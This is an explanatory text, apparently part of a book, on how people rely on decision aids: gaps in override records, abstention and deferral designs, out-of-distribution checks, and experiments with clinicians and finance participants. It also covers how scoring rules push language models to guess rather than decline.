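The bank's records contain only the first two rows, which are the same in both columns. If a default costs ten times what a repaid loan earns, the refusals saved the bank money in the first column and lost it money in the second. Nobody can tell which happened by studying the 900 loans more closely.

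The gap also affects repairs to the aid. Suppose the officers rightly refused applicants whose employer was about to close, a fact missing from the application form. If the bank retrains the aid on the 900 loans it granted, the new version will predict a 5% default rate for similar applications. The bank may then decide it no longer needs the officers. Without them, it would grant all 1,000 loans, and 7.5% would default.

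The records also reveal only some of the mistakes officers make when they override the aid. If the borrower defaults, the records show that the officer was wrong to grant the loan, but no one finds out whether a refused applicant would have repaid. A manager who reviews the records will therefore see only the mistaken approvals, and officers will learn to refuse more people. Bail judges face the same imbalance when they jail defendants whom the algorithm would have released.

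Accepted advice also needs review, because a user who follows a wrong recommendation leaves no override to investigate. Nor does a low override rate prove that the aid is useless to people who already agree with it. *Over-Relying on Reliance* (2025) argues that studies of clinical aids focus on trust, reliance, acceptance and task performance, and so miss other ways the aids may help clinicians. For example, a critiquing system that finds nothing wrong with a technologist's answer might save her from asking a colleague, but the override log would not record that benefit.

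The problem is much smaller when the outcome becomes known whatever the user does. If a dispatcher sends a truck on the detour, she can still find out later whether the pass closed. An engineer can test the freezer after the nurse moves the vaccine.

Where that is impossible, an organisation can compare people who receive similar cases but make different decisions, as the researchers did with bail judges. The bank could also grant loans to a random 20 of the 100 applicants its officers refused. If 6 of them default, the true default rate among the refused could be anywhere from about 12% to 54%. That range is wide but well above the 5% among the other borrowers, so the officers were probably noticing something real. A hospital could not ethically do the same with patients its doctors believe to be in danger. It would have to ask independent experts to review a random sample of accepted and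 rejected advice, and those experts may share the doctors' blind spots.

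## Designs that make the aid show its limits or stay silent

An aid can also protect users from bad advice through *abstention*, which means withholding its advice on cases where that advice is likely to be wrong and leaving the user to decide them alone. MYCIN did something like this when it replied "unrecognized response" to a bacterium its rules did not cover. Modern aids, however, usually abstain on cases they could answer but score as doubtful.

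### Trading answers for accuracy

The designer first chooses a score for how far to trust the aid's answer on each case, usually the aid's own confidence. She then sets a cut-off, and the aid gives advice only when the score is above it. A higher cut-off lowers the aid's *coverage*, the share of cases on which it gives advice, and normally lowers the error rate on those cases. To choose the cut-off, she runs the aid on past cases with known answers and plots the error rate against coverage.

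Suppose a route planner makes 100 errors in 1,000 cases, and the 200 cases it is least certain about contain 60 of them.

| Cases with advice | Errors in the advice | Share of advice that is right |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100 | 90% |
| 800 | 40 | 95% |
| 700 | 35 | 95% |

Withholding the 200 least certain cases halves the error rate. The last row shows what may happen if the designer raises the cut-off a little further. Suppose 30 of the 40 remaining errors are routes that send tall trucks towards low tunnels, because the planner has no field for height. The planner gives these routes high confidence scores because it calculates the scores from the same incomplete data, so a moderately higher cut-off can catch only the other 10 errors. If it withholds 100 more cases and catches 5 of those errors, users lose 95 pieces of good advice and the error rate stays at 5%.

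The 95% figure also leaves out the 200 withheld cases, which users now have to solve without advice. The planner would have been right on 140 of them, or 70%. With the planner's help, a dispatcher who accepts 95% of right advice and corrects 40% of wrong advice would have got 78.5% of these cases right. Abstention improves her results only if she can beat 78.5% on her own, and these cases are probably harder than average.

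Swanson (2010), in *Response Criterion Placement Modulates the Effects of Graded Alerting Systems*, tested four aids with people searching for an abnormal "cell" among others on a screen. One aid always gave a definite answer and was right 84% of the time. The other three distinguished targets equally well but reported "uncertain" when the evidence was weak, and their definite answers were right 90%, 94% or 96% of the time. If the evidence was normally distributed, these three gave definite answers on about 81%, 62% and 50% of trials. People detected targets better with any of the four aids than alone. The aids that could report uncertainty tended to help more than the one that always answered, but the difference was not statistically significant.

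### Deferral to the user

A fixed cut-off doesn't depend on who will decide the case if the aid gives no advice. A system that uses *deferral* also estimates how likely the user is to be right. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) gives the rule that a system should hand over a case when the user is at least as likely to be right as the system's best answer.

Suppose the planner assigns 90% confidence to a route over the mountains, but the dispatcher drove that road for years and gets 95% of such cases right. The planner should leave that decision to her. On a route to an unfamiliar port, the planner's confidence is only 60%, but it should still give its advice because the dispatcher would be right only half the time. If the planner abstained whenever its confidence fell below 80%, it would wrongly give advice on the mountain route and withhold it on the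 port route.

To apply the rule, a designer needs records of the user's past decisions and the right answers. But the user's accuracy may have changed since then, even within the same day. Mou and colleagues cite a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, who correctly cleared 82.7% of the healthy cases early in the morning but only 71.7% late in the morning. Their own system tracks such changes. They tested it on an image-sorting task with simulated experts, whose accuracy varied like that of three real annotators. It raised combined accuracy by 0.9 to 3.5 percentage points over a system that assumed constant accuracy. Replaying the annotators' real answers gave similar gains, although one of the three was too small to distinguish from chance.

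The system never handed a case to a person in these tests, so the results rest on the assumption that a person who is handed a case does as well as she would have done anyway. The system also gets data on her performance only from the cases it hands over, so if it stops handing them over when she is tired, it may not detect that she has recovered. The bank's loan records had the same kind of gap.

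Handing a case over to a person can also waste the aid's information. *To Ask or Not to Ask* (2025) gives an example where the machine and the expert each have information the other lacks, and combining the two is more accurate than choosing one of them to decide. The nurse with the vaccine freezer likewise needed both the alarm and the thermometer to estimate the risk.

*To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) points out that because people's time is also limited, the burden of handing over a case changes with the situation. If each of the planner's 200 withheld cases takes six minutes to solve, they add up to 20 hours of work. A cut-off that works on a quiet morning may leave trucks waiting on a busy one.

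When several people could take a case, it also matters who gets it. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) compared a learning algorithm with a rule that sent cases below 50% confidence to a randomly chosen expert. The experts the algorithm chose were right substantially more often, although the researchers had created the differences in expertise artificially.

### Tests for unfamiliar cases

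An aid can be confident when it is wrong, so designers need error checks that do not rely on its confidence. One such check, out-of-distribution detection, tests whether a case resembles those the aid learned from.

A common version of the test uses the aid's internal features, which are the numbers a neural network computes from each image. It measures how far a new image's features are from those of the training images. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, trained a network to recognise aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. The distance test separated dogs from the familiar images with an AUC of 0.537, barely better than guessing. A network can tell cats from trucks without learning what distinguishes cats from dogs, so its features for cats and dogs largely overlap.

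Other versions treat low confidence as a sign that an input is unfamiliar. This can flag a familiar input that is hard to classify, such as a blurred photograph of a cat, and miss an unfamiliar one, such as a dog that the network labels a cat with high confidence. Li, Lu and colleagues argue that larger models and more data do not remove the problem, because the network still learns to distinguish the categories it was given.

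These tests catch some unfamiliar cases. Li, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, gave familiarity and confidence separate scores and cut-offs, and accepted an answer only if it passed both. On a standard set of image tests, using both scores instead of one brought notable gains when the unfamiliar images were very different from the training images, but only marginal gains when they were similar.

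Unfortunately, users need the most help with inputs that differ only slightly from the training data. A doctor can tell without software that a photograph is not an X-ray, but she may well need a warning that an aid trained on adults' wrist X-rays is being used on a child's.

An accurate aid may still be bad at recognising unfamiliar cases. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) tested 21 methods of detecting unfamiliar images on 56 networks that had the same architecture but different training, using eight sets of such images. A network's accuracy on ordinary images did not reliably predict how well the methods worked on it. The hospital buying a fracture aid would have to test its accuracy and its ability to recognise unfamiliar cases separately.

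Even a perfect familiarity test would miss the tall trucks, because a truck with a 4.3-metre load looks exactly like thousands of trucks in the planner's data that got through the tunnel.

### Required data and adjustable assumptions

The most direct remedy for a missing fact is to have the user supply it. The planner could withhold its recommendation until the dispatcher enters the height of the load. If the entries are accurate, this would prevent all 30 tunnel errors. At 10 seconds per entry, entering heights for all 1,000 trucks would take nearly three hours, so the planner should require the height only when a possible route has a low tunnel. If that happens 100 times, the entries would take about 17 minutes.

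A required-data check can also cover how old the data is. The planner could block any recommendation of the pass if the road authority's last update is more than two hours old. Similarly, the second Epic sepsis model gives unreliable scores in the first hour without a blood count, so the software could withhold the score and name the missing test.

Such a check covers only the facts that someone thought to list. It can also do harm if a hurried dispatcher types "3.9" just to get past the box, because the planner then uses a false height instead of having none. Designers can reduce this risk by letting the dispatcher enter "unknown" and then showing which route would be right for a low load and which for a high one.

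When an assumption is about the future, the user cannot know the right value, but the aid can still show her the assumption and let her change it. The earlier planner recorded the mountain pass as open, although there was a 20% chance that it would close. It could instead show that the pass is cheaper if the chance of closure is 0% or 5%, and that the detour is cheaper if it is 10% or 20%.

The planner can also display the chance of closure at which its advice changes, which here is 5.6%. The dispatcher may not know whether the chance is 15% or 25%, but she only needs to judge whether it is above 5.6%.

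The experiment with airline pilots shows why letting users change the settings may not be enough. Pilots with the constraints design could adjust the limits on turbulence and rain, but no setting let them account for an error in the forecast, and three of the ten still chose the risky eastern route. A planner that automatically recalculated the routes with each storm moved some distance from its forecast position might have shown them the gap closing, even if they hadn't thought of that possibility themselves.

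Designers still have to choose which assumptions to vary. Ten assumptions with two possible values each give 1,024 combinations, far too many to show a user. If the versions she sees agree, that is reassuring only about the assumptions that changed between them, since all of them would send the tall truck to the tunnel. The used-car buyers put too much trust in agreement between two verdicts from the same model, and users could easily do the same here. A user who dislikes the advice could also adjust the assumptions until she gets the answer she wants.

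### How clinicians respond when an aid abstains

Simulations of abstention usually assume that when an aid withholds advice, people decide as if they had no aid. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in a preregistered study of 259 clinicians, *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*.

The clinicians treated written cases based on real patients with acute respiratory failure, meaning they could not get enough oxygen or clear enough carbon dioxide. Each patient could have pneumonia, heart failure, chronic lung disease, or any combination of them, and each condition had its own treatment. An AI model estimated the likelihood of each condition. The clinicians first treated three cases without AI. The researchers then randomly assigned the clinicians to see either every prediction for six more cases, or "the model defers to you" in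 place of predictions that were wrong.

The results below cover only the conditions for which the second group's software withheld a prediction, or would have done.

| | No AI | Predictions shown | Predictions withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Unneeded treatments that clinicians gave | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Needed treatments that clinicians omitted | 31% | 41% | 42% |

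Withholding the predictions brought unnecessary treatment back to its original level, but clinicians omitted needed treatments as often as when they saw wrong predictions. Jabbour and colleagues note that undertreatment may be the more harmful error for these patients. Although the clinicians had confirmed beforehand that a withheld prediction did not mean the patient was free of the condition, some may still have read it that way or focused on the conditions whose predictions they could see.

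The rise in omissions from 31% to 42% was statistically significant, but the remaining loss of accuracy, from 62% to 55%, was not. The cases without AI always came first, so tiredness or haste later in the survey may explain part of both changes.

The aid in this study abstained much more accurately than a real one could. The researchers knew the correct diagnoses and used them to withhold every wrong prediction, along with a few right ones to make the system less perfect. A real aid would still show wrong predictions made with high confidence, so its users would face some wrong advice as well as the effects of abstention.

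Experience with decision aids may limit the rise in omissions seen with abstention. Among clinicians who had never used a decision aid at work, omissions were 13 percentage points higher with abstention than without AI, compared with 2 points higher among those who had. This difference was not tested for significance, and the experienced group also included more physicians and more older clinicians.

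### An experiment with random abstention

Abstention may also change how people treat the advice they do receive. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026) studied this in a preregistered online experiment on personal finance. The researchers recruited 600 people and analysed 455 after excluding those who failed attention or comprehension checks or were flagged as bots. Of these, 213 had an AI adviser that always gave advice and 242 had one that sometimes abstained.

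Each participant made eight decisions, such as choosing a credit card or a retirement plan. Every decision had four or five options, two of them good and the rest clearly worse. Participants chose an option, saw the AI's message, and could then change their minds. They never learned whether they had been right.

In the abstention group, the researchers randomly picked two decisions from the third to the sixth and showed "No advice available" instead of a recommendation. On two such decisions, they recommended an alternative good option to the other group. On the last two decisions, they advised both groups to switch to a good option they had not chosen, and measured how often people followed the advice. All the advice in the experiment was sound.

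| Participants | Always advised | Sometimes not advised | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rated themselves expert (115 people) | 38.2% | 53.3% | +15.1 points |
| Everyone else (340 people) | 73.4% | 68.1% | −5.3 points |

After adjusting for factors such as participants' confidence and first choices, the effect of abstention was about 19 percentage points more positive for self-rated experts than for the others (p = 0.014). Self-rated experts were participants who scored in roughly the top 30% on questions about their own financial skill. The fall among the others could easily be due to chance. Participants' actual accuracy did not predict how they responded to abstention.

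Among the self-rated experts, abstention seems to have done more to prevent a decline in acceptance of advice than to increase it. When their first answer was wrong, those who always received advice took it 57% of the time early on and 41% later. In the abstention group, the figures were 61% and 67%. This comparison is based on only 182 decisions.

Wolczynski and colleagues suggest that confident people tire of comparing every recommendation with their own view. Self-rated experts in the abstention group did report less mental effort (2.1 versus 2.6 on a five-point scale), while the others reported no difference. But in the researchers' analysis, the reduced effort accounted for an increase in acceptance of only about 2.3 percentage points, so most of the effect remains unexplained.

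The comparison group may explain this. Its members received two extra pieces of advice that told them to choose a different option even when their first choice was equally good, which might annoy anyone who knows the subject. The researchers found no sign that more disagreement led to less acceptance, but the group had only a few dozen self-rated experts, so the study could have missed a moderate effect.

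The researchers withheld advice at random, so both groups received equally accurate advice. The experiment can therefore show that users respond differently to later advice of the same quality when a system sometimes abstains and tells them it does so deliberately. It cannot show whether users decide well on doubtful cases when the aid abstains, because the withheld cases were no more doubtful than the rest. It also cannot show whether users would become better at rejecting wrong advice, because they never received any.

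When an aid actually abstains, greater acceptance of the advice it does give could be good or bad. The planner discussed earlier gives advice on 800 cases and is correct on 760. If each case has two possible answers, and users accept both correct and incorrect advice 15 percentage points more often, they get 114 more cases right and 6 more wrong. That is a clear gain if all errors are equally serious. But if all 6 are trucks stuck in tunnels, and each does 20 times as much harm as an ordinary error, the greater acceptance does slightly more harm than good.

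### Telling users how reliable the advice is

An aid can show doubtful advice rather than withhold it, and state how likely the advice is to be right. In the drone experiment by Du and colleagues, showing people predictive values or the overall share of correct outputs helped them more than showing sensitivity and specificity.

A program's overall accuracy can still mislead users when the event is rare. The vaccine-freezer program is right on 90% of mornings, but only 15.5% of its alarms are real. A nurse who hears an alarm needs the second figure, perhaps worded as "about 15 in 100 alarms like this are real". The program must also calculate this figure for her freezer, because the same alarm on the old freezer is right half the time.

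Researchers have also tried graded alerts, such as "caution" for a possible threat and "warning" for a probable one. Swanson reviewed these studies and found mixed results. One of the more successful designs was for a task in which people had to steer close to a target without hitting it. The display drew a circle around the target that grew as its position became less certain, which helped people avoid collisions. Drawing storms this way might have helped the airline pilots, since the gap between two uncertain storms would have looked narrower.

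More information does not reliably help users tell right advice from wrong. In the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, explanations and other forms of help improved appropriate reliance in seven and worsened it in five. Six reported no explicit effect. The traffic-light ratings and benchmark scores that physicians saw beside ChatGPT's advice were more promising.

Language models can express doubt in words or decline to answer. Wolczynski and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which phrases such as "I'm not sure, but..." reduced overreliance when people used a model to look up information. They also report that people tend to find refusals frustrating, although the studies they cite concern refusals made for safety reasons rather than for lack of knowledge.

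Models may give wrong answers partly because developers optimise them to respond even when the response is unlikely to be correct. A test encourages this if it gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank. A guess with a 20% chance of being right then earns 0.2 points on average, so guessing always beats declining. If each wrong answer lost a point, the same guess would lose 0.6 points on average, and a model trained for a high score would do better to decline.

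Expressions of doubt are useful only if they are more common with wrong answers than with right ones. Suppose a model answers 900 of 1,000 questions correctly, and flags 60% of its wrong answers and 20% of its right ones as uncertain. The flagged answers are right 75% of the time and the others about 95% of the time, so the user can tell which answers are more likely to be wrong. She should check the flagged answers against another source rather than reject them all, because rejecting them would discard three right answers for every wrong one.
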